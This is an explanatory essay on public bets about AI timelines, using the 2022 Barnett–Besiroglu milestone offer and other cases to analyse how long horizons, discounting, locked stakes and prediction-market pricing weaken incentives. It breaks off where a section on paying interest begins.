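# Betting on AI progress over long horizons: why distant payoffs weaken incentives, and whether repeated short contracts help

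## What a bet reveals, and the 2022 offer to bet on AI timelines

People who follow artificial intelligence disagree about how soon it will match human abilities, and some of them bet money on the answer. Most of these bets are between two people who announce the terms publicly, often on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, or on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good. In June 2024, for instance, Vasco Grilo announced a €10,000 bet with a deadline of the end of 2027 in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. A year later he bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8%.

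Much of the disagreement is about events five to ten years away. People have little reason to make a bet that pays so late, or to think hard before making it. In March 2022 Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who studies trends in AI, suggested replacing one long bet with a series of short contracts on the same question. Two weeks later he and Matthew Barnett, who also forecasts AI progress, included the idea in a public offer to bet on AI timelines, meaning how soon advanced AI will arrive.

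### Odds, price and credence

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The simplest bet on a claim is a contract that pays $1 if the claim comes true and nothing otherwise. A buyer with credence p who pays a price c wins 1 − c with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so the buyer's expected profit is p − c. A seller whose own credence is p has an expected profit of c − p. So people whose credence is above the price should want to buy, and people whose credence is below it should want to sell. The break-even credence is the one equal to the price, where a person expects to gain nothing by buying or selling.

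Two people betting privately usually express the terms as odds, the ratio of their stakes. Someone who risks $a to win $b is in effect paying a/(a+b) for each dollar of the pot, so odds of 1:1 correspond to a price of $0.50. They also need to agree in advance on rules for deciding whether the claim came true. Applying those rules is called the bet's resolution.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between two forum members, Remmelt and Marcus. Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that a crash would happen by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as meeting at least two of three criteria, which include the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic. Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5,000/30,000, or about 16.7%. He put it at roughly a quarter, which gives him an expected profit of 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500. Marcus put it at about 4%, which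 gives him an expected profit of 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800. The bet only moves money from one to the other, but their expected profits add up to $6,300 because they disagree about the chance of a crash.

### Why people who argue want bets

In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama a strong favourite for re-election, offered one of his critics a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times* called this inappropriate for a Times journalist. The economist Alex Tabarrok took Silver's side in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the best-known defence of such bets. In a follow-up on Marginal Revolution (2013), he argued that the tax not only takes money from careless talkers but also reduces careless talk, because people who may have to bet think harder and speak more precisely.

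According to LessWrong's guide to betting, someone offered a bet that looks profitable given their stated beliefs should either take it or revise those beliefs until it no longer looks profitable. The guide allows exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. EA Forum's *Betting* gives more social motives. People offer bets to signal how strongly they hold a view, to find the point a disagreement depends on, or to challenge a critic they think is insincere.

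Bets are appealing in arguments about AI because they need a date and a test, while the arguments often depend on vague words like "soon" and "dangerous". A bet also isolates the disputed claim in a way that an investment does not. Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* considers someone who predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% and is told that he should therefore buy shares. If share prices already reflect that forecast, he has no reason to buy, but he can't use that excuse to refuse a bet on the unemployment rate itself.

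### What an accepted bet shows

A bet shows only whether a person's credence is above or below the probability implied by the odds. By taking his side at 16.7%, Remmelt revealed that his credence was higher than that, but someone at 20% or 90% would have done the same. Marcus revealed only that his was lower. Their exact figures are known because both men volunteered them.

Under the betting interpretation of belief, which the philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson set out, a bet reveals a person's exact credence only if the person is willing to take either side. The bet is then fair for that person, and the ratio of its price to its prize equals the credence. Tabarrok proposed a similar scheme for Silver. The newspaper would stake part of his salary at the odds his model implied, pick the side at random and tell him which side he had only after the election. Silver would then have no financial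 reason to prefer either candidate. But because the side is random, his average winnings are zero whatever odds he names, so it is hard to see how the scheme would reward accuracy financially. An opponent who chose the side would supply that reward, because Silver would lose on average whenever his stated odds differed from what he believed and the opponent noticed.

Even the bound can be misleading, because the risk of a bet depends on everything else its holder owns, as the economics blogger Noah Smith pointed out in a passage quoted in *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. A person may accept poor odds because the bet pays when money is most useful. Remmelt described his own bet as this kind of hedge. If the market crashed, he meant to give the winnings to someone organising communities against weakened AI companies. He might therefore sensibly have accepted the bet with a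 credence somewhat below 16.7%. Tabarrok replied that such cases are unusual, since most private bets create an asset that nobody can easily match or cancel out elsewhere. That seems right for his example, a wager on what some expert will say, but it is less convincing for bets on AI, because AI affects the jobs, savings and plans of many of the people making them.

A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records the objection that a fair price measures the chance both that the claim is true and that the prize is paid, which may be much lower than the chance that the claim is true.

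A bet also quickly becomes outdated as evidence of what the bettor believes. Remmelt later cut his estimate to about one in eight, which gave his side an expected loss of $1,250. He stood by the commitment, so the open bet then reflected his earlier view.

### The offer of April 2022

In early April 2022 a LessWrong user responded to a week of striking AI papers with a post now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The user estimated a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in only three to seven years, and called on the leaders of effective altruism to switch to urgent advocacy among AI experts, with restrictions on computing power as a goal. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) quoted the claim. On 10 April the user withdrew the call for an alarm as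 rash but stood by the estimate of how likely roughly human-level AI was.

The reply had appeared the day before. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the claim strongly overstated and worried that it would push the movement's leaders into something hasty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though its exact meaning is itself in dispute.) They offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by a given date:

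- A model, or several combined, scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices. Self-driving projects do not count.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator.
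- A model scores above 80% on the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem that passes every test.
- An AI system shows it can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks a cabinet, reliably, without breakages and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

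A taker could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at 1:1 odds, or 1 January 2030 at 3:1 odds in favour of Barnett and Besiroglu, which meant putting up $3,000 against their $1,000. In both versions the taker wins if at least two of the seven come true by the deadline.

The rules for resolution were longer than the offer itself. The robot counted as reliable only if its error rate was below 1%, and a demonstration video without malfunction figures was not accepted as evidence. If the two sides disagreed, they would email the first author of the paper or video and ask whether the system qualified. For the cars, the evidence had to be a credible document from Tesla that counted the errors human drivers had stepped in to prevent. Commenters pointed out gaps in these rules. One asked why only Tesla counted when Waymo might get there first, and another doubted that anyone would bother to film and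 time all the dishwashing. A robot could have the skill for years without the milestone counting as met. This illustrates the Stanford note's point, because anyone taking the bet had to consider the chance that somebody would publish the right evidence as well as the chance that the machine would work.

### Whether the odds tested the claim

The 3:1 version drew the sharpest criticism. A taker would risk $3,000 to win $1,000, so they would need a 75% chance of winning to break even. Someone who thought two milestones 80% likely by 2030 would expect to make $200, while someone who thought them 30% likely would expect to lose $1,800. The post being challenged had claimed only a little over 30%, and several commenters wondered why its author would accept. Someone who believes 30% can consistently decline a bet that needs 75%. One critic said they agreed with roughly everything in the original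 post but still didn't want the bet.

Barnett and Besiroglu answered that the milestones fall well short of general AI, so anyone who gave dangerous systems a 30% chance should give a much higher chance to AI reaching two of the milestones. They found it baffling that general AI could be imminent while AI still struggled with mathematics word problems, driving and doing dishes.

Suppose a believer gives dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and agrees that its arrival would make two milestones certain. That accounts for 30 of the 75 percentage points the bet requires. The other 45 must come from the 70% of futures without dangerous AI, so the believer must think two milestones are at least 64% likely in those futures (0.45/0.70). Many people might think so, but they could accept the original claim without believing this.

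The retracted post's writer also disputed the premise, replying that a system could become dangerous through exceptional skill at software engineering while understanding the physical world little better than the models of 2022 did. The writer therefore considered the car and robot milestones largely irrelevant. In the scenario the writer had imagined, the likely milestones were MMLU and APPS, which would have been just enough for a taker to win the bet.

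The even-odds bet for 2026 was a better test. It required a credence of only 50%, though much of the 30% probability applied to later years. The post's writer had also said that within three years "the big changes will be obvious" even if no runaway improvement had begun. Someone who believed that should have found even odds attractive, and the writer did express interest in taking the bet.

Other readers drew the opposite conclusion from the odds, that Barnett and Besiroglu must themselves expect advanced AI soon. The odds didn't show this either. At 3:1 in their favour, the two would expect to profit on average if they thought there was more than a 25% chance that at most one milestone would be met by 2030. Barnett said he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but had made it because the odds still favoured him. He also saw a wide gap between models that do well on benchmarks and models that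 transform the economy. When some readers complained that the post gave no argument for long timelines, Barnett replied that it was only a bet, and that people would offer far fewer bets if each one had to come with an essay.

A direct test of the 30% claim would have needed odds near 30%, with a taker risking, say, $300 to win $700 if extremely dangerous systems arrived on schedule. It would also have needed a definition of "extremely dangerous" that both sides could apply, and a payout that would still be useful to the winner. The seven milestones were easier to check and might well be reached while money was still useful, but they were less closely connected to the disputed claim.

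Barnett and Besiroglu also acknowledged that "betting incentives can be weak over long time-horizons", and the later of their two deadlines was nearly eight years away. So they let takers choose a series of two-year contracts running until the deadline. These would follow a procedure Besiroglu had sketched in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), which lets bettors settle early based on their updated beliefs about the odds.

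## Why a payoff years away gives little reason to bet

Besiroglu's note in *Tamay's Shortform* starts with two people who disagree about a distant question, can't find a nearer-term one they disagree on, and only want bets that pay within about five years, so they make no bet. Even when two people disagree sharply, a distant bet can be more trouble than it's worth. They must research the question and agree on terms now, and sometimes put up the stake now, but the winner is rewarded only when the bet resolves. People also value money they will get in eight years less than money they get now, and some think AI may have made money nearly useless by then.

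People often treat these premises as one, though they apply to different bets and have different effects. One critic of the 2022 offer combined them, complaining that "money is worth nothing to the dead" and that a taker would lock up their money for eight years to earn 33%. The 33% return matters only if the taker has to hand over the stake at the start, while the value of money after the claim comes true matters either way.

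### The cost of handing over a stake

In a funded bet, both sides hand over their stakes at the start, while in an unfunded bet the loser pays at the end. Only a funded bet has an opportunity cost, meaning the return the stake would have earned elsewhere.

One person who took the 3:1 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet risked $1,500 to win $500. The bet was to run about 7.7 years, from April 2022 to January 2030. If the taker had to hand over the $1,500 at the start, a win would return $2,000, a gain of 33%, or about 3.8% a year. Invested at 5% a year, the same $1,500 would grow to about $2,180, so even a taker who was certain to win would end up about $180 worse off than by investing. Ten-year US government bonds paid close to that rate in late November 2026, yielding 4.85%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). They yielded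 less when the offer appeared, but the critic was comparing the bet with index funds, which hold shares.

More generally, suppose $1 invested elsewhere grows to $G by the time the bet resolves. Someone who pays c for a funded contract gives up cG at resolution, so their break-even credence is cG instead of c. In the 3:1 bet, c is 0.75 and G is about 1.46, so the taker's break-even credence is 109%. The even-odds bet for 2026 lasts only about 3.7 years, and its break-even credence rises from 50% to 60%.

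The other side also loses the use of its money. If Barnett and Besiroglu had handed over $500 for the 2030 bet, they would have needed a 36% chance of winning instead of 25%. At any odds, the chances of winning that the two sides need add up to G. Both can therefore expect to beat their outside return only if the probabilities they assign to the claim differ by more than G − 1. At 5% a year, that is 5 percentage points for a one-year bet and 46 points for a bet lasting 7.7 years, unless whoever holds the stakes pays interest on them.

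Even a one-year wait can make a bet with a thin margin not worth placing. *The present value of a bet's payoff* gives the example of a $0.98 contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year. If a bank deposit pays 2%, the contract beats it by only 0.04%, and fees would more than erase that advantage.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes two nearly identical bets that the economist Bryan Caplan made with different waits. In 2017 he paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and in 2026 he paid Greg Colbourn $250. Each agreed to pay back double, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 2030. Caplan counts the first wait as twelve years and the second as under four. Doubling his money therefore returns about 6% a year in the first bet and about 19% or more in the second, which he calls a much better deal.

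Grilo made a similar allowance in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, where he too paid at the start. Assuming that he could earn 5% a year elsewhere for 3.67 years, he needed a payoff of more than 1.20 times his stake. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* (2025) describes Grilo's bet with Manheim on US unemployment, in which he risks $2,000 to win $1,000. It gives a break-even probability of two thirds with no allowance for delay, which is correct as long as no money moves until the end.

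The 2022 offer required no deposit either. A taker could leave the $1,500 invested until 2030 and then collect $500 or pay the $1,500, so the critic's comparison with index funds doesn't apply to the bet as offered. But a taker who kept the money in a low-interest account instead of shares, to be sure of being able to pay, would give up some expected return.

### Discounting an unfunded bet

Discounting applies even when both sides keep their money. A person with a discount rate of r values $1 paid in T years at 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. Suppose they will win $b with probability p and lose $a otherwise, with all payments at the end. The bet is then worth

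(p × b − (1 − p) × a) / (1 + r)^T

to them today. The delay divides the gain and the loss by the same number. It makes the expected profit smaller, but it can't turn a profit into a loss, and the break-even credence remains a/(a + b).

Someone who thought the 3:1 bet 80% likely to succeed would expect to make 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $1,500 = $100 in 2030 if the bet were unfunded. That is worth $69 at the start with a discount rate of 5%, and $34 with a rate of 15%, which is a small reward but still a reason to accept. If the bet were funded, the same person should refuse, because they would get back $1,600 on average, while investing the stake at 5% would produce almost $2,200.

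A discount rate of 15% is high, but some people who bet on AI may have rates close to that. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn estimated his borrowing cost at about 10% a year and worried that it could exceed 15%. People also have reason to discount more if they think money might stop being useful to them for reasons unconnected with the bet. A 10% chance of that each year is roughly equivalent to adding 10 or 11 percentage points to the discount rate.

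Using one discount rate for every bet is a simplification, because people who dislike risk care about more than their average profit. Grant, Johnstone and Kwon (*The cost of capital in a prediction market*, 2019) found that such people should discount a contract more heavily when they think it is unlikely to pay. By that reasoning, the buyer of a contract on an unlikely AI catastrophe needs a higher return than the seller.

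### Research and negotiation have to pay for themselves

Discounting can't make a good unfunded bet bad, but it can still put people off because the work of betting comes before the payoff. Someone who is 65% confident of winning a $500 bet at even odds has an expected profit of 0.65 × $500 − 0.35 × $500 = $150. The table shows what that profit is worth on the day they make the bet.

| Paid after | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 15% |
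|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $136 | $124 | $113 |
| 5 years | $118 | $93 | $75 |
| 8 years | $102 | $70 | $49 |

Suppose that checking the evidence and agreeing on the rules takes three hours, which the person values at $30 an hour. At any of these rates, the $90 of work is worth doing for a bet that pays in two years. At 15%, it stops being worthwhile if the bet takes longer than about three years and eight months to pay.

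Delay also gives people less reason to research a bet they already mean to make. Suppose the same person could do more research, which is equally likely to raise their credence to 85% or lower it to 45%. They would make the bet at 85%, expecting to gain $350, and decline it at 45%. The research raises their average profit from $150 to $175, so it is worth up to $25 of effort if the bet pays immediately. If the bet pays in eight years and they discount at 15% a year, the research is worth only about $8.

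Working out a bet on AI can take a lot of effort. Barnett told his critics that coming up with good concrete bets on timelines is "really damn hard", and the rules for the seven milestones had to cover details ranging from cloud computing prices to broken dishes. He later wrote that, after thinking more carefully about each milestone, he considered it a bad bet to have offered, even for someone with fairly long timelines. He was surprised that more people hadn't tried to take it, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have seen that the predictions were poor. We would expect this if neither side had much reason to do the research, but it doesn't prove that the long wait was the cause, because people also make careless bets about next month.

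Raising the stakes can make a distant bet worthwhile, because the work involved doesn't grow with the stake. Someone with a credence of 65% who discounts at 15% a year would need to stake about $920 on an eight-year bet to cover $90 of effort. Many people can afford that, but a larger stake increases the possible loss and makes it more important that the other side can be trusted to pay eight years later.

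### When winning changes what money is worth

One commenter on the 2022 offer wondered what a winner would gain if AGI arrived before 2030, and doubted that either side would still care about the bet by then. Someone who bets on AGI arriving by 2030 would collect only if it did, when money may be nearly useless, but would have to pay if it didn't, when money would be as useful as ever. A discount rate doesn't capture this difference because it reduces gains and losses equally.

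Let v be the value of an extra dollar if the claim comes true, divided by its value if the claim turns out false. A person with credence p who buys an unfunded contract at price c expects a gain proportional to

p × v × (1 − c) − (1 − p) × c.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even credence:

p* = c / (c + (1 − c) × v).

When v is 1 this is just the price. Other values of v move it a long way.

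| Value of a dollar if the claim is true (v) | Price $0.25 | Price $0.50 | Price $0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| The same | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Half as much | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| A tenth as much | 77% | 91% | 97% |

As v approaches zero, the break-even credence approaches 100% at every price. A person who is 90% sure that AI will soon make money almost worthless can therefore sincerely hold that view and still refuse an even bet. Even without human extinction, v can fall. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Forecasters have an incentive to answer no, because the reward is worth less to them if the answer is yes. If someone wants money only to reduce the danger from AI, it may lose its value to them once the outcome can no longer be changed,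 even if that happens years before any catastrophe.

The effect can also go the other way, as in Remmelt's hedge. Someone who expects AI to take their job but leave shops and banks working could sensibly pay $0.50 for a contract they think has only a 40% chance of paying.

As long as v is above zero, better odds can make up for the lower value of the winnings. A believer who has a credence of 50% and thinks money will be worth a tenth as much if the claim comes true would still buy at any price below about $0.09. A sceptic with a credence of 5% should be willing to sell at that price even if v is 1. The two can bet, but an onlooker who reads the price as a probability would conclude that the believer's credence might be as low as 9%.

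A person's bets may not reveal her beliefs if money is worth more to her in one outcome than in another. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence that he will stay paralysed is 10%. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, her credence is about 18% by Tsakas's formula. Bets on the recovery alone can't show which figure is right, however many she considers, because both combinations of credence and value would lead to the same choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, treats this as the main problem in working out beliefs from preferences. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating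 Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that a person's other stakes in an event can also distort the probabilities they report.

Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else that the person doesn't care about once they know the outcome. Suppose the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial. His wife puts the chance that he received it at 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. These answers fit the known 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 25%, which means she puts his chance of recovery without the drug at 10%. The method wouldn't help much with a bet on human extinction. To give her a reason to answer carefully, someone has to reward her answer about each outcome if that outcome occurs, and the reward has to be worth something to her then. The method also doesn't shorten the wait for the reward.

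A simpler adjustment is to change the resolution date. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (January 2025), Grilo made a standing offer to bet against short timelines. He acknowledged that the bet gets worse for the other person if they think he is less likely to pay in a world with superintelligent AI, or if donations would do less good there, and he was willing to move the date to compensate. A later date gives AI more time to arrive, which raises the other person's credence that they will win. At even odds, someone who would value money half as much if they won as if they lost could ask for a date by which they think the claim is more than 67% likely to come true. This works only if there is such a date, and it may lengthen the wait.

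A commenter asked about timing, since someone with short timelines may value a donation now much more than one made after winning. Grilo replied that he was assuming donations do about as much good at one time as at another, because donors have an incentive to move money to whenever it would do more. That assumption is reasonable for a large foundation that can shift its spending between years, but less convincing for a person who thinks money can help for only a few more years. In the discussion below the offer, Grilo also said he had proposed similar bets to several prominent people worried about AI, without success.

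Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones partly avoid this problem. One person interested in the bet said they were betting on frightening progress by the deadline, not on runaway self-improvement.

### Learning too late whether one was right

Money aside, a long bet is a poor way to improve one's judgement. Someone who makes eight-year bets one after another, starting at 25, will see only five resolve by 65. Sempere points out that forecasters on long questions get few chances to predict, check the result and improve. They can practise on short questions, but what they learn may not carry over. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting the next month but could be wrong for the next decade.

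Forecasters may also build a good reputation by underestimating rare risks. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. As Sempere notes, it will take 50 years on average to occur, and until then the people who said roughly 0% will have the better record. The chance that nothing happens over any ten years is about 82%. An employer or reader who picks forecasters by their record will therefore usually prefer the ones who ignored the danger.

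Sempere's account of the forecasting community suggests that few people are well placed to do the necessary research. Most forecasting websites don't pay their forecasters, and the rest pay badly, so forecasting is usually a hobby. The scoring on Metaculus, one of the largest of these sites, has rewarded people for answering many questions, which leaves little time for each. Hobbyists also tend to leave as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable.

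There isn't much evidence on how well people forecast over such periods. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his research "declined toward chance five years out". *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) reports a more encouraging result, with experts achieving a Brier score of 0.07 on forecasts 25 years ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. But the questions were about things that change slowly, where predicting no change often gives a good score, so the result is not much reassurance about AI.

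### Why some people bet anyway

Many people make long-term bets for reputation, despite the delay. One person who wanted to take the 2022 bet said that the sum wouldn't change their life much and that they wanted to convince people they took their own beliefs seriously. Colbourn also said that the signalling value of his bet with Grilo was important to him. A commenter thought the long discussion that followed showed Colbourn had got what he wanted, even if he could have found far better odds.

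This kind of reward arrives on the day the bet is announced, so an eight-year wait for the outcome barely reduces it. That explains why public bets on AI exist, and perhaps why the stakes are often small. But the reward doesn't restore the incentive to be accurate, because the bettor gets the attention whether or not they are right. Someone betting for attention may also accept odds they think are unfavourable, which makes the bet a worse guide to what they believe.

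Reputation can discourage bets too. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, social pressure to behave normally is the main reason people who fear an AI catastrophe still save for retirement and buy life insurance. Even people who learn they are dying change their ordinary spending surprisingly little. If social pressure is the main reason, changing the payment terms would remove only some of the reluctance. The post also points out that a person can be right about the danger but still lose money by getting the date wrong, for example by betting on collapse by 2030 when it comes in 2032.

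Adjusting the stakes for inflation, as Caplan does, solves only part of the problem. The 2022 offer adjusted the cost of computing hardware for inflation, but not the stakes. If prices rise by 3% a year, $500 paid after 7.7 years buys only what about $400 buys at the start. Adjusting the stakes fixes this for winners and losers alike, but it doesn't replace the rest of the return that the staked money could have earned. With investments earning 5% a year and the whole pot rising by 3% a year, the taker of the 3:1 bet would need a credence of 87% to break even, which is possible, unlike 109%, but still well above the 75% implied by the odds.

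Many people hold thirty-year bonds, so a wait of eight years can't be intolerable in itself, but bondholders earn interest while they wait. Thirty-year US government bonds yielded 5.295% on 23 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If a holder could reinvest all the interest at that rate, $1 would become about $4.70 after thirty years. The two sides of a bet have an average return of zero before any interest on the stakes. Bondholders also don't need to negotiate terms, and they can sell whenever they change their minds.

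People who buy long-term bonds and people who would bet on AI arriving soon may also have different beliefs. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low real interest rates at the time showed financial markets were rejecting the idea of transformative AI within ten years. Bond buyers presumably expect money to be useful when the bonds pay out, but many of those who would bet on AI arriving soon are much less sure of that.

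## Locked stakes in prediction markets, and paying interest on them

Like bondholders, bettors in a prediction market can sell a contract at any time if someone will buy it. But they must put up the money for each bet in advance, and until recently that money usually earned no interest. A long wait distorts market prices, which matters to more than just traders because journalists and researchers quote those prices as probabilities.

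### How a market holds both sides' money

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, offer a Yes contract and a No contract on each question. Yes pays $1 if the event happens, and No pays $1 if it doesn't. If one trader offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, the market can match them, take the combined $1, and hold it until it can pay the winner. So when the price of Yes is c, a trader who bets against the event pays 1 − c for No.

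*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* notes that two people betting privately can avoid locking up money by making an unfunded bet. A market of strangers can't easily do this, because winners would have to rely on every loser to pay.

Buyers of Yes and buyers of No both want a lower price when they have to wait longer for the payout. They can't both get one, because the prices of Yes and No add up to $1. If Yes becomes two cents cheaper, No becomes two cents more expensive. The effect on the price depends on which side loses buyers faster as the wait gets longer.

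### Why long waits push prices toward 50%

In *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, Antweiler (2012) traced the distortion to how much each side stakes. Traders stay out unless they expect to gain more than their money would earn elsewhere, and the side with the larger stake gives up more of those earnings by trading. At a price of $0.20, a Yes buyer stakes $0.20 and a No buyer stakes $0.80. Someone who thinks the price is two cents too low expects to gain 10% on their stake, while someone who thinks it is two cents too high expects to gain only 2.5%. If the contract resolves in a year and other investments pay 5%, only the Yes buyer has a reason to trade.

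If $1 invested elsewhere grows to $G by resolution, the break-even credence for buying a Yes contract at price c is cG. A person with credence p expects to receive 1 − p from a No contract that costs 1 − c, so they should buy No only if p is below 1 − (1 − c)G. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, call the range between these two thresholds the no-trade region. If money elsewhere grows by 10% before resolution, the region at a price of $0.20 runs from 12% to 22%, which is eight points below the price but only two points above it.

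The table shows what happens at the same price if other investments earn 5% a year. The last column gives the lowest Yes price at which someone certain the event won't happen could break even by buying No.

| Years to resolution | Yes buyers need a credence above | No buyers need a credence below | Lowest Yes price for a certain No buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 16% | $0.05 |
| 2 | 22% | 12% | $0.09 |
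| 3 | 23% | 7% | $0.14 |
| 5 | 26% | No credence is low enough | $0.22 |

If the contract pays $1 in five years, even someone certain of No would do better to keep the $0.80 and earn 5% a year, which would turn it into $1.02. They would buy No only if someone else paid at least $0.22 for Yes, so without such a buyer there is no trade.

Losing more No buyers than Yes buyers doesn't necessarily raise the price, because each No buyer can afford fewer contracts. In Page and Clemen's model everyone has the same budget, so at $0.20 a No buyer holds a quarter as many contracts as a Yes buyer. If credences lie evenly around the price, these smaller holdings exactly offset the wider gap on the No side. The price rises if more people have credences just below it than just above it, which is likely when most traders think the event improbable. When most think it probable, the reverse is likely, and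 the price falls. So the wait tends to make prices below $0.50 too high and prices above $0.50 too low.

Antweiler's model gives the same result for traders who dislike risk. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, restates it with a formula for how much each person buys. For people with the same wealth and attitude to risk, purchases are proportional to

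Yes: ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(c / (1 − c − ψ))

No: ln((c − ψ) / (1 − c)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

where ψ = 1 − 1/G, the part of a future dollar's value that the wait removes. Suppose half the traders have a credence of 15% and half have a credence of 26%. With no wait, purchases of Yes and No balance at a price of about $0.20. With a two-year wait and an outside return of 5% a year, they balance at about $0.23, although nobody's beliefs have changed. The number of contracts they trade falls by about 93%.

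Both models assume that traders hold contracts until resolution. In practice, traders can sell early, which helps those who need the money. But the buyer must then wait for resolution and will offer a price that reflects the wait.

### What real prices show

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on Intrade, a real-money prediction market that has since closed. They used over 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets, nearly all of which lasted a month or more. If prices were accurate probabilities, contracts at $0.20 would pay off 20% of the time. They paid off 15.3% of the time, and contracts at $0.80 paid off 87.4%. The bias was larger in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Page and Clemen suggest that political markets may attract more people trying to move the price, but they leave the question open.

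The bias was stronger for contracts more than 100 days from resolution, for which Maresca puts it at 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of $0.20 and $0.80. That range needs some caution because Page and Clemen present the comparison as a chart, and 4.7 points is also the gap they report at $0.20 across all times to resolution.

Locked money isn't the only possible cause of this mispricing. People know less about distant events, which makes forecasts less accurate, but that alone wouldn't make $0.20 contracts pay off 15% of the time. Traders would also have to overweight unlikely outcomes, as racetrack bettors have long done. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, describes the wider research on whether market prices match outcomes as broadly positive but mixed.

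A test of trading profits fits the explanation based on waiting. Page and Clemen noted the bias in the earlier half of their markets, then applied a simple rule to the later half, buying Yes above $0.50 and No below it. The rule earned 9.55% on average before discounting, but the gain disappeared for a trader with a discount rate of 25%, who therefore had no reason to correct the prices.

Their model has trouble explaining extreme prices, however. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody interested only in profit should pay more than about $0.95 for a contract that resolves in a year or more, but some Intrade traders did. Page and Clemen suspect that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a message through the price. If so, when a long wait drives away people who trade for profit, the price depends more on people with other motives.

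Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, tried to separate the cost of waiting from traders' doubts. They treat a contract's price on Polymarket as a probability multiplied by a discount factor:

price = p × D

D is 1 for immediate payment and falls as the wait grows. A price of $0.96 could therefore mean a 96% probability with no discount, or certainty with a 4% discount. To distinguish between these, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts whose outcomes were almost certain. For months, No on the question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at around $0.96. A buyer would gain about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, so the price made sense even for someone certain that No would win.

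They kept markets in which one side stayed at $0.90 or above for seven straight days and didn't later reverse sharply. For each length of wait, they treated the highest prices in this group as the value of a near-certain dollar. The implied discount averaged 3.06%, 4.36% or 6.89% a year, depending on how close to the top they set the cutoff.

Gebele and Matthes then used these discounts to correct the prices. Among contracts at $0.90 or more, the gap between the price and how often the contracts paid off had grown by about 1.7 percentage points per 100 days of waiting. After the correction, it grew by only 0.9, 0.7 or 0.2 points, a reduction of 48% to 88%. The reductions were slightly larger when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to another, so the result doesn't depend on estimating the discount and testing the correction on the same contracts.

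The 88% figure is the least reliable. If some of the contracts used to estimate the discount weren't quite certain, the estimate includes doubt about the outcome as well as the effect of waiting. Dropping markets that reversed also removes some favourites that lost, which may exaggerate the original gap. The finding applies to contracts that were already close to $1. Across all prices, the correction improved the Brier score by less than 1% at every horizon, because most of the error in distant forecasts comes from ordinary uncertainty.

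The formula also can't hold for both sides of a contract, since Yes and No together cost $1. If a near-certain No costs $0.96, then Yes costs $0.04, even if the people buying No put the event's chance at zero. A discount on the likely outcome therefore makes the unlikely one look more probable than those buyers think it is.

### Paying interest, and other ways to free the money

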